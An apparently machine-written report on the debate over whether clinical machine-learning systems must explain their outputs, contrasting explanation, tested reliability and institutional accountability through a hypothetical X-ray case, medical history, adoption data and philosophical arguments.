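# Must medical AI explain each decision? Explanation, tested reliability and institutional accountability in clinical machine learning

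## The dispute and the systems it concerns

The dispute over explainability in medical AI is about whether software that helps diagnose or treat patients must give reasons for its output, and what should count as a reason. Many clinical systems use machine learning, a family of methods that derive a decision rule from past cases instead of following rules written by a person. Such a system may return a diagnosis or a risk score without any reasoning that a doctor could check. Some physicians, philosophers and computer scientists hold that nobody should rely on an output without an explanation of it. Others think demonstrated accuracy is enough. Another proposal is that the institutions that build and deploy a system should explain why it deserves reliance and remain accountable for it.

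In a hypothetical case, a hospital's software checks chest X-rays and marks one film, from a 61-year-old man with a persistent cough, as "probable lung cancer". The radiologist sees only a rib crossing a blood vessel. If she follows the software and it is wrong, the man gets an unnecessary CT scan, weeks of worry and possibly a lung biopsy. If she overrules it and it is right, a treatable tumour keeps growing. She asks why she should rely on the software.

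The vendor could show her a heat map, a copy of the X-ray with colour over the patch that most influenced the output, so she could see whether the colour sits on the rib crossing she had looked at or elsewhere. Or the vendor could give her the test record, which shows the share of cancers the software caught among earlier patients and how many false alarms it raised, but nothing about this man. The hospital could also tell her who built the software and from whose X-rays, how it performed on the hospital's own machines, who reviews its mistakes, and whom to call about this case. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call this last account an institutional explanation and argue that a clinician can make little use of a heat map or an accuracy score without it.

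Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against a need for explanation. They found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the publications span. They describe a "reliabilist" camp, which ranks accuracy above explanation, and a "principlist" camp, which wants explainability to be a principle of medical ethics alongside autonomy and justice.

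### An old demand

Doctors were asking computers for reasons long before neural networks came into clinical use. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It used several hundred if-then rules that the researchers had drawn up with specialists. When MYCIN prompted for a laboratory result, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were easy to produce because MYCIN could display the same rules it ran on.

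Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, asked physicians what they would want from such programs, and the ability to explain advice ranked highest. (Shortliffe was MYCIN's principal author.) The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted, not what helps them decide well.

A printed rule also omits the medical reason behind it. William Swartout noticed this in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could show that it had lowered the dose because the patient's blood calcium was high, but not why high calcium mattered. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, described a system that generated the advisor from a store of causal facts about the heart and a store of treatment principles, and kept a record of the steps. It could then add that high calcium and digitalis together can set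 off a dangerous heart rhythm. Swartout wanted justification, meaning the reasons the advice is medically sound, as well as the steps that led to it. The radiologist's heat map explains less than either program, because it shows her where the software found its evidence but not why that patch should mean cancer.

### How a model learns, and why nobody can read the result

The X-ray software has no rules to print, because nobody writes down what a tumour looks like at any point in its development. Its developers start with, say, 100,000 old chest films, each labelled with whether the patient turned out to have lung cancer. The software is a deep neural network, which consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a score between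 0 and 1. The weights are random at first, so the scores are worthless. After each batch of films, a training procedure compares the scores with the labels and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the films, the errors stop shrinking, and the developers test the network on films they had kept back.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, distinguish two kinds of opacity in such a network. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data produced these weights. Learning procedures are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the cases, so the same 100,000 films in another order could yield a different network. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell, by inspecting the network, why this film gets this score. A radiologist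 with the complete file of weights would face millions of numbers, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

Size alone can make inference opaque. A decision tree, which is a branching series of if-then questions, is easy to follow when it fits on a page but practically impossible to follow when it has a million branches, even though each branch is plain. Training can still be transparent in a large model. If the parameters are simple frequencies, such as how often a given finding goes with a given disease, anyone with the data can recompute one of them, however many there are. A single weight in a neural network can't be recomputed this way because training adjusts all the weights together, a little at a time, in an order that affects the outcome.

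In this report, a black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, even if the vendor has published everything about it. Secrecy is a separate problem, which a contract or a regulator can sometimes fix by requiring the vendor to show its code.

Medicine uses many tools that few of their users understand, but Theunissen and Browning give three reasons for making special demands of machine learning. Machine-learning systems often give a diagnosis, and so act as a second opinion, whereas older tools supplied information for the doctor's own diagnosis. They pick up faint, abstract relationships that no doctor would think to look for. And many of them rely only on correlation and cannot tell a relevant pattern from a spurious one. This third reason applies most directly to the radiologist's film. If most of the cancer patients in the training set had their X-rays taken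 on one particular machine, traces of that machine could raise the score as effectively as a tumour.

### Readable models and added explanations

One response is to build a model that a person can read. CURB-65, a bedside score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over, and a higher total means a higher risk of death. A doctor who doubts the total can see which point she disagrees with. CURB-65 is called interpretable because its computation serves as the explanation. Machine learning can also produce interpretable models, such as short decision trees and point scores, though researchers disagree about how much accuracy these models lose, if any.

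A post hoc explanation, such as a heat map, leaves the black box unchanged and uses a second method to approximate what the model does. Because it is an approximation, the explanation can be wrong. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. A heat map can look sensible to a radiologist and still have low faithfulness.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local (or per-decision) explanation covers one output, as the heat map does. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients, such as by plotting how predicted risk changes with age. CURB-65 provides both, but with a black box the radiologist could easily get one without the other. A heat map of this man's film would not show that the software gives higher scores to all films from portable machines. A global summary might show that but still leave her unsure how the software reached this film's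 score.

Hatherley and colleagues caution against treating these issues as one problem with one solution. They distinguish the technical problem of opening a black box from the ethical problems of using one, such as whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output, whether she can detect bias in it, and how she should settle a disagreement with it. Information about reliability may resolve some of the ethical problems even if the system remains opaque. The radiologist's complaint is a disagreement with an output, and it is an open question which sort of information would settle it.

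### What a test record contains

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test does not flag. Suppose the X-ray software scores 90% on both, and that 20 of every 1,000 patients who come for a chest film have lung cancer (all these figures are invented). The software will flag 18 of the 20 patients with cancer and 98 of the 980 without it. Of the 116 flagged patients, only 18, or about 16%, have the disease. Despite the software's high scores, a flagged patient about whom the radiologist knows nothing else is unlikely to have cancer, so the word "probable" on her screen would be misleading.

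Both figures depend on the threshold the developers set. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

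AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, even though a patient who scored 0.8 now scores 0.4. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that about 80% of those who score 0.8 turn out to have it. Calibration may matter more than ranking to someone deciding on a biopsy, and a high AUC does not guarantee it.

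Each of these figures describes particular patients. The films that developers hold back for testing usually come from the same hospitals as the training films, with the same scanners and similar patients. External validation means testing the model on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data. Any claim of system-level reliability must specify how often the system is right, for which patients, on which task and in which setting, because an accuracy figure of 90% alone omits most of what a radiologist would want to know.

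### Advising, acting and writing out reasons

In the invented case, the software advises, but the radiologist can disagree and her name goes on the report. If the hospital instead let the software clear normal-looking films without any human seeing them, nobody could ask for reasons until a patient came back ill. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for compulsory explanation fail to distinguish these two arrangements and treat any use of unexplainable AI as automated decision making. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but the case against black boxes in general much weaker.

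Regulators have begun to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a non-binding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning systems that compose new text or other material. The paper outlines a possible way to sort devices by risk. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one axis runs from purely informational output to fully autonomous action, and the other from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of the informational end and prescribing medication as an example of the autonomous end. The X-ray software would sit near the informational end of the first axis and the severe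 end of the second.

The form of the output also matters. An image classifier or a risk score takes a fixed kind of input and returns a label or a number. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, accepts open-ended questions, may answer similar questions differently, and can write several fluent paragraphs of reasons for suspecting cancer. These paragraphs resemble the explanations Swartout wanted, but they are further output from the same opaque network, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation that produced the diagnosis. They can also contain medical errors that sound plausible.

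### How widely hospitals use them

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorized for sale in the United States. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations through the end of 2025, including 331 in that year, compared with an average of two a year before 2016. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, put the total at 1,614 in September 2026, with 1,230 in radiology. The radiologist's situation is therefore the typical one, at least among authorized devices.

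The totals include updated versions of old products as new entries, and Lee and Youn stress that authorization is not the same as adoption. Authorization also does not imply a trial in patients. About 96% of the devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko describes this route as needing no new clinical trials.

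The best figures on adoption come from the American Hospital Association's surveys. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of US hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or give them a risk score, within their electronic health records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 57% used predictive AI built into the record in 2025. A change in the questionnaire is a more likely cause of the drop than hospitals switching off that many models in a year. In the 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images.

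Language models have spread faster. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into the health record in 2024. Richwine and colleagues put the comparable share for 2025 at 61%, or 77% counting tools outside the record. So far, hospitals use these tools mostly for paperwork. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is drafting the clinical note from a recording of the visit. About 54% reported AI for clinical decision support, but that category includes both predictive and generative tools.

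Mesko also states that no device on the FDA's list runs on a large language model. Even if that is right, the list would leave out much of what clinicians consult. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, for example, describes a two-month pilot in which a hospital's internal medicine division used ChatGPT Enterprise.

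## The case for explaining every output

According to Blackman and Veerapen, the figurehead of the principlist camp is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. On this view, a hospital that gives a radiologist a cancer score without reasons withholds something she needs to do her job properly, however good the score is. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, observe that critics still object to the lack of explainability in AI systems, even though these systems have outperformed people at certain analytical tasks. They treat explainability as a medical, legal, ethical and social question as well as a technical one.

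### Three problems for the clinician

Defenders of explaining every output hold that a clinician who lacks the reasons for an output cannot solve three ethical problems: justification, bias and disagreement. Hatherley and colleagues take this list from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who did not share the view and titled her 2020 paper *Against interpretability*. Someone can accept that all three problems are real and still deny that explaining the model is the way to solve them, so each problem needs a separate assessment of how much an explanation would help.

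According to *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, a responsible clinician should be able to justify any diagnosis by tracing the steps that led to it, or at least reconstructing them afterwards. If a radiologist orders a biopsy because software scored the film at 0.8, she cannot explain the step that decided the matter. Calling the software an aid doesn't help much, because the score still influences how she reads the film. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that professional guidance is unfair to clinicians, because it holds them responsible for decisions they make with AI, including those that rest on outputs they have no realistic way to question.

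Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, make the same case in terms of trust. They distinguish reliance, which rests on past performance, from trust, in which a person knowingly accepts a risk and depends on how somebody will behave. A patient trusts her physician in this way. If the physician defers to software, he needs good reason to believe in it himself, and Mattioli and Pelillo think he lacks that reason when the software is opaque, however accurate it is. In their view, a list of how much each input contributed may be enough for telling a patient her risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a mechanism, or a counterfactual account of how the result would differ if the facts were different, neither of which the radiologist's heat map provides.

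One objection to requiring explanations is that doctors already depend on experts whose reasoning is opaque. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* concedes that a specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance cannot state her reasons, and that the colleague who accepts her report trusts a process he cannot reconstruct. It still separates the two cases, partly because a surgeon who doubts a radiologist's report can phone her, ask what else she considered, and expect her to answer for the report later. This difference is real, but explaining each decision may not remove it. The surgeon cannot ask a heat map a follow-up question, but could ask a named person at the hospital who knows the software.

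The standard example of the second problem is a model that learned to treat asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. As Blackman and Veerapen recount, the asthmatic patients in its training data had done well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. A doctor who used the scores to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care. Alex John London, the philosopher whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as the leading reliabilist, disputes that this was bias, because the model estimated the chance of death under standard care, which was low for these patients. With fuller records of who received which treatment, he argues, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is very dangerous for a pneumonia patient outside intensive care.

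London may be right about what the model estimated, but someone had to notice that asthma was lowering the scores before anyone could see that the estimate was unsuitable for deciding whom to admit. That supports a global explanation, which would show how the model treats asthma across all patients, at least as strongly as it supports explaining each output. Developers could use a global explanation before any patient was at risk, whereas a doctor who sees "asthma: lower risk" beside one patient's score has to catch the mistake on a busy shift. Blackman and Veerapen also point out that poor data damages readable and unreadable models alike, and opponents of compulsory explanation reply that testers can check a black box for systematic bias without knowing how it works inside. Experiments on how well explanations expose spurious patterns in practice are covered later in the report.

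Disagreement may be the most serious of the three problems. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that machine learning brings trade-offs in what clinicians can know and what they ought to do, rather than the plain improvement many people had expected. They borrow from philosophy the idea of peer disagreement, in which two equally competent parties differ over a claim. *The Deception of Certainty* applies this idea to a physician, whose standing comes from training and experience, and a machine-learning system, which seems to have similar standing because of its enormous datasets. The physician must then decide how much weight to give the machine's answer.

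The radiologist would compare reasons with a human colleague. If the colleague pointed to the shadow she had already recognised as a rib crossing a vessel, she could explain it and keep her view. If the colleague pointed to a faint density behind the heart, she would look again. A score of 0.8 alone gives her no reasons to examine, so she can only defer to it or ignore it. One argument that Blackman and Veerapen collected is that this creates a "rationally irresolvable situation". Another is that it could lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors follow the machine dogmatically.

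*The Deception of Certainty* concedes that nobody knows how likely such standoffs are. A radiologist could also resolve one without an explanation if the hospital had recorded earlier films on which the software reported cancer and a radiologist disagreed, and knew from follow-up who was right. She could then weigh the software's score by how often it had been right in those disputes. Its overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because most films are easy and the two would agree on them. But even the rate for disputed films would be an average over many cases, while a good reason could settle the dispute over this one.

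Grote has since argued in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem only to the extent that it may undermine efforts to make a model work beyond its original setting or to help clinician and machine decide well together. If so, the need for explanation varies from one system to the next, and a rule that every output must be explained needs further support.

### The argument from the patient's values

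The patient may supply that support. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer, months to live, and a granddaughter due in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy, but his software recommends palliative care. Bob tells her that the software is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and that its recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than doctors' unaided judgment. He can't tell her why it recommends palliative care in her case, but he follows the recommendation.

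The argument against Bob has several steps:

1. What benefits a patient depends on her circumstances and priorities. Six extra months with severe side effects may be worth having for a woman who is waiting for a birth, and a burden for a man who has settled his affairs.
2. A good treatment decision therefore has to fit the patient's values.
3. The patient must also be able to see why it fits. Suppose a doctor who has known her for thirty years tells her to trust him, because he knows what she cares about, and suppose he is right. She has good evidence that the choice suits her, yet he has still set himself up as the authority over her body.
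4. So she needs an account that connects the treatment with her values, which she can then assess for herself.
5. A black box that recommends treatments gives her no such account.

Alice's case shows why the last step matters. The software may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause her severe discomfort for a long time, or that it wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. She might accept either reason. She would reject the recommendation if the software had just traded months she wanted for comfort she hadn't asked for. Bob doesn't know which explanation is right, so he risks overriding her if he follows the software and wastes whatever it has learned if he ignores it. Muralidharan and colleagues call this machine paternalism.

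The ethicist Rosalind McDougall earlier proposed value-flexible AI, which would ask the patient for her preferences and use them as an input. Muralidharan and colleagues think this helps but cannot go far enough. A questionnaire that covered everything a patient might care about would be far too long, and a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. Priorities also change, so a patient who has refused six more months of suffering may reconsider when her daughter becomes pregnant.

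The argument is stronger than the usual appeal to informed consent. Opponents of compulsory explanation, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, answer that appeal by saying that consent "has never required a mechanistic understanding of an intervention, only its risks and benefits". Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors routinely treat idiopathic illnesses, whose cause is unknown, and diagnose by ruling out alternatives, and that nobody in the literature objects to this on grounds of consent. These points don't answer Alice's question, which is why palliative care is right for someone who hopes to live another six months, not how anything works.

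An explanation of the model probably wouldn't tell her. Muralidharan and colleagues show this with another patient, Hal, whose software also recommends palliative care. A post hoc method reveals that the model gave heavy weight to the fact that Hal plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. The explanation is faithful, but Hal learns nothing from it about whether palliative care suits him. He may even reject the advice because the reason looks silly, and end up with a treatment that is worse for him. A sound argument from his own values to the recommendation would help him, even if the model had never used it. One such argument is that the nausea and mouth sores of chemotherapy would spoil the meals he most looks forward to.

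Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose a hypothetical system, Justifiable AI, in which a second program writes possible justifications for the first program's recommendation. The physician checks them against the medical facts, and the patient checks them against her values. In Alice's case, the second program might report that chemotherapy would add only six months and moderately reduce her quality of life. Alice would reply that six months is what she wants, and she and Bob would choose chemotherapy.

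The Hal example depends on an assumption, which Muralidharan and colleagues state openly, that the AI may already have proved reliable on factual matters. If it has, the badminton is only a curiosity, but otherwise it is the kind of spurious basis that the second problem concerns, and Hal's doctor should want to know about it. Asking the program for reasons also carries a risk, because a program that can write a plausible justification for any recommendation can write one for a bad recommendation, and the only protection is a physician who knows enough to recognise the error. The patient's argument thus establishes a duty to give reasons for the treatment, not a duty to explain the software's computation. It also applies much more directly to treatment advice than to diagnosis, because the patient's values affect what to do about a tumour but not whether a shadow on an X-ray is one.

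### Approximate explanations or readable models

People who want explanations disagree about which kind would count. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she complains that research in this field has strayed from the needs of real problems. She also finds the word "explanation" misleading, since here it refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

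Rudin's main argument concerns post hoc explanations. If one matched the black box completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and the hospital could use it instead. Any other explanation differs from the model somewhere, and a doctor looking at a single output can't tell whether it is one of the cases where the two differ. Her practical rule, as reported in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), is to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless somebody has demonstrated that no interpretable model can reach the same accuracy.

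Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. They first cite an experiment in which such explanations improved functional understanding, which is roughly the ability to predict how a system's output would change if the input changed. An account can be useful in this way without being literally true, as idealised models in science often are. Being able to predict that the pneumonia score would fall if the patient were ten years younger helps a doctor decide how much weight to give the system.

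Hatherley and colleagues claim two further benefits. The first is that explanations can make a clinician and a machine more accurate together. Their main evidence is a study of radiologists, which this report examines with the other clinician experiments. The second is that explanations can give a clinician evidence to justify her decision, particularly alongside information about the system's reliability and an institutional explanation of the kind Theunissen and Browning describe. Critics say that post hoc explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence. Hatherley and colleagues answer that human experts' explanations have the same faults, and that medicine relies on them anyway. Designers can also reduce the risk by showing several explanations instead of one, or by making the clinician wait 30 seconds or commit to her own judgment before she sees the machine's.

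One of their own examples shows the limits of this defence. A manager rejects an improvement to the company's technology, citing lack of money, when he actually fears for his own position. Lack of money is still a good reason to refuse, but he would refuse again if the money turned up, so anyone who had planned around his stated reason would be misled. An unfaithful explanation has the same weakness. Functional understanding was meant to let the radiologist predict what the software will do with the next film, but she may find the heat map a good reason to accept this score and still predict wrongly.

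Rudin's argument therefore proves less than she intends, because imperfect explanations can still improve decisions overall. But this reply doesn't assure a radiologist that the particular explanation she is reading is a good one, which weakens the case for requiring an explanation of every output. It does support offering post hoc explanations where trials show that they help.

### When the less accurate system does more good

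The usual objection to both branches is that explanation may reduce accuracy, and in medicine errors can kill patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the risk. Rudin denies that explanation has to reduce accuracy, which is a separate dispute. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mostly argue as if it does, and claim that a less accurate but more interpretable system could still leave patients better off.

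They argue that patients benefit from what clinicians do with an output, which depends only partly on its accuracy. They cite a review which found that experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is also more common when users find the system opaque. Clinicians also use these systems for different purposes. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, but others only wanted it to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would then interpret themselves. For the second group, knowing why the system had marked an area might be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

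In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers that radiologists would miss on their own, a black box flags 90 and a readable model flags 85. If radiologists act on two-thirds of the black box's correct flags and four-fifths of the readable model's, the black box leads to treatment for 60 patients and the readable model for 68. At these detection rates, the readable model leads to treatment for more patients whenever radiologists act on the black box's correct flags less than about 94% (85/90) as often as on the readable model's.

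The sum leaves out false alarms. If reasons also make radiologists more likely to act on wrong flags, as automation bias could, needless biopsies would offset some of the gain. The argument therefore depends on how clinicians behave with each kind of system, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard write that nobody can know in advance which will benefit patients more. They show that test accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them, citing the lack of evidence in 2022 that even very accurate systems had improved patients' health, but they don't ask hospitals to reject black boxes.

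In 2022 they were also less hopeful about post hoc methods than Hatherley and other co-authors were in a later defence. They thought such methods could not currently combine high accuracy with real understanding, partly because different people need different explanations. An explanation that makes sense to an engineer auditing the system may mean nothing to a physician, and one simple enough for a patient may be of little use to either.

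### Explanation as a condition of legitimacy

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes a political argument for explanation that does not depend on better outcomes. He draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons they could accept. Because health is among a person's most important interests, Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect it. He argues that although human minds are opaque too, human decisions take place within institutions, such as courts, appeals and administrative reviews, that demand and record reasons when an individual's own account is incomplete.

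Critics have used the point about institutions against him. One reply, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that public reason has always required good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, but never full transparency about how medical tools work. The reply adds that existing legal procedures for evaluating AI tools can provide both without making the tools explainable. A regulator that approves the X-ray software after reviewing its tests has a public reason for letting hospitals use it. The man with the cough can ask to see that reason and can request a second reading of his film.

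This reply works well for a tool that advises on a diagnosis, but it is weaker when the system helps ration care. Blackman and Veerapen also quote an argument that fairness in allocating scarce medical resources requires a public rationale and an open way to revise decisions. A patient who loses a transplant to somebody with a higher score can't appeal effectively if the only available reason is that the scoring system is usually right. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a human who takes a black box's output into account can still explain and reconsider the decision. That is true if she has other grounds for it, but if the waiting list simply follows the score, she has no further reason to give the patient, who still can't appeal effectively.

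### What members of the public prefer

People who argue from values and legitimacy speak on behalf of patients, but some researchers have asked the public directly. In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries in England that weighed accuracy against explainability. Members of a citizens' jury hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views, so they should be better informed than people answering a quick poll. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that the jurors were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. They say this appears to support London's view that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows how. Blackman and Veerapen cite separate evidence that the public trusts accurate medical AI more than understandable medical AI.

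These findings count against the claim that patients themselves insist on an explanation of every output, but they do less damage to the rest of the case. The juries' result is a comparison between healthcare and other fields, so many jurors may have wanted explanations in medicine too. The jurors also had to choose between explanation and accuracy, and people who would give up an explanation for a more accurate diagnosis may still want one when they can have both. Blackman and Veerapen note that some patients want far more detail than others about their diagnosis and care. Alice could not have used a general preference for accuracy to decide whether to have chemotherapy.

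## The case that demonstrated reliability is enough

The jurors who ranked accuracy above explanation held a view similar to that of Alex John London, who set out the reliabilist camp's main argument in 2019. London thinks that people who demand explanations idealize medicine. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works, and some patients have been harmed when doctors relied on a persuasive theory instead of a careful test.

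### Treating patients without knowing why

London's first premise is that medicine rarely meets the standard of explanation found in structural engineering. An engineer can say why a bridge needs a particular beam, because engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate what will happen within a small margin of error. Other people can then question her choices. London accepts this as a model of expertise, but doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have also given lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

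His second premise is that plausible theories are dangerous when knowledge is this patchy. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Another theory, about how cancer drugs act, led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, which also harmed patients needlessly. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer because those who took it were getting more lung cancer and dying more often. London infers that a rigorous test of whether something works usually deserves more confidence than an account of why it should.

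The third premise is that opening a black box would reveal only the associations that machine learning has picked up, which may or may not reflect causes. London's example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and treats a negative cocaine test as a sign that they will. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates, or what she could change to keep the patient at home. She may even be worse off if she mistakes the association for a cause and acts on it. Since less accurate diagnosis leads to illness and death, London concludes that medicine should validate a system for a specified task rather than insist on explanations.

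The history supports only part of this conclusion. The surgeons had a theory of the disease, whereas a heat map is meant to show what the software used. The mastectomy trials show that a theory can't replace a test, but they don't show that reasons are useless once the test is done. If the radiologist learned that her patient's score came from a mark left by a portable X-ray machine, she would have good reason to discount it, even though she had learned nothing about the causes of cancer. London could reply that testers should have caught this by trying the software on films from other machines, which is a good reply if somebody ran that test.

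### What London would require first

London sets demanding conditions, which his critics often leave out. Developers should state which uses they have validated a system for, as a drug's label lists its indications, and regulators should discourage other likely uses. London draws the same lesson from the pneumonia model, whose scores suited one question but not another. Developers should also test the system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. Before a hospital adopts the system, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the moment the system is used, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. The hospital should then keep auditing it as clinical practice changes.

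In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay from the year before, London adds that testing should be independent and that developers should disclose what affects performance. He also asks medical schools to teach doctors enough statistics to use the results. Most devices on the FDA's list took the 510(k) route, so a hospital cannot assume that a product on the market meets these conditions. London's argument supports 510(k) devices much less strongly than the thoroughly tested systems he describes.

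Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, support a similar policy for different reasons. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to pursue those goals. They caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes their fuller standard, which includes proof that patients' outcomes improve and that the system does not disproportionately affect marginalised groups. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, likewise warn that the benefits of explainable AI "are not what they appear".

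Ghassemi and colleagues' argument depends on how well current explanation methods work, so a better method could weaken it. London's third premise would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation, because it would still be a list of associations.

### How far a model resembles a drug

Under what Holm calls the Validation View, a clinician may use a black box's output if the system has met the standards for evaluating drugs and devices. Its defenders say that doctors already prescribe drugs that did well in trials but whose mechanism is unknown, and that nobody thinks this irresponsible.

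Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. Even a model that never changes can go out of date. In their example, an algorithm learns that patients from a certain postcode, where a factory releases toxins, tend to have severe cancers. When a scan is doubtful, it correctly favours a serious diagnosis for those patients. The factory then closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still favours the serious diagnosis. Some patients have tumours removed that would never have troubled them, and since they recover, nobody notices the mistake. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose such overtreatment.

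A model's performance may also carry over to new settings less reliably than a drug's effect. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that researchers often expect a drug's measured effect to carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. They answer that this is a fault in the model and its training data, that an open record of development would reveal it, and that an explained model can fail to transfer too. They are probably right that explaining each output wouldn't fix the problem. But if models transfer less well than drugs, a single successful trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, and London's repeated testing and auditing become essential to his case.

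Another quoted argument is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows her own reasons and can decide not to prescribe it if her patient's age or ethnicity was rare among the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with a black box's training data in the same way. However, she can do this only for characteristics that were recorded. Developers usually record age and sex, but they may not think to record which X-ray machine took the film.

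Another difference may matter more to the radiologist. Unlike a drug, the X-ray software produces a claim about the patient, which can contradict her own reading. A laboratory test is therefore a closer comparison. If a laboratory reports dangerously high potassium, a doctor who knows that damaged blood cells leak potassium into the sample can ask for fresh blood. She doesn't need to understand how the analyser works, but she does need to know when its results may be misleading. London's condition that developers find out where the software is inaccurate would give the radiologist similar knowledge, which in some cases would serve her as well as an explanation of the individual score.

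### Computational reliabilism

London argues mainly from medical history, while the philosopher Juan Durán and his co-authors use a theory of knowledge to support a similar conclusion. They adapt Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In Goldman's analogy, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* contends that people in general already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning without saying so.

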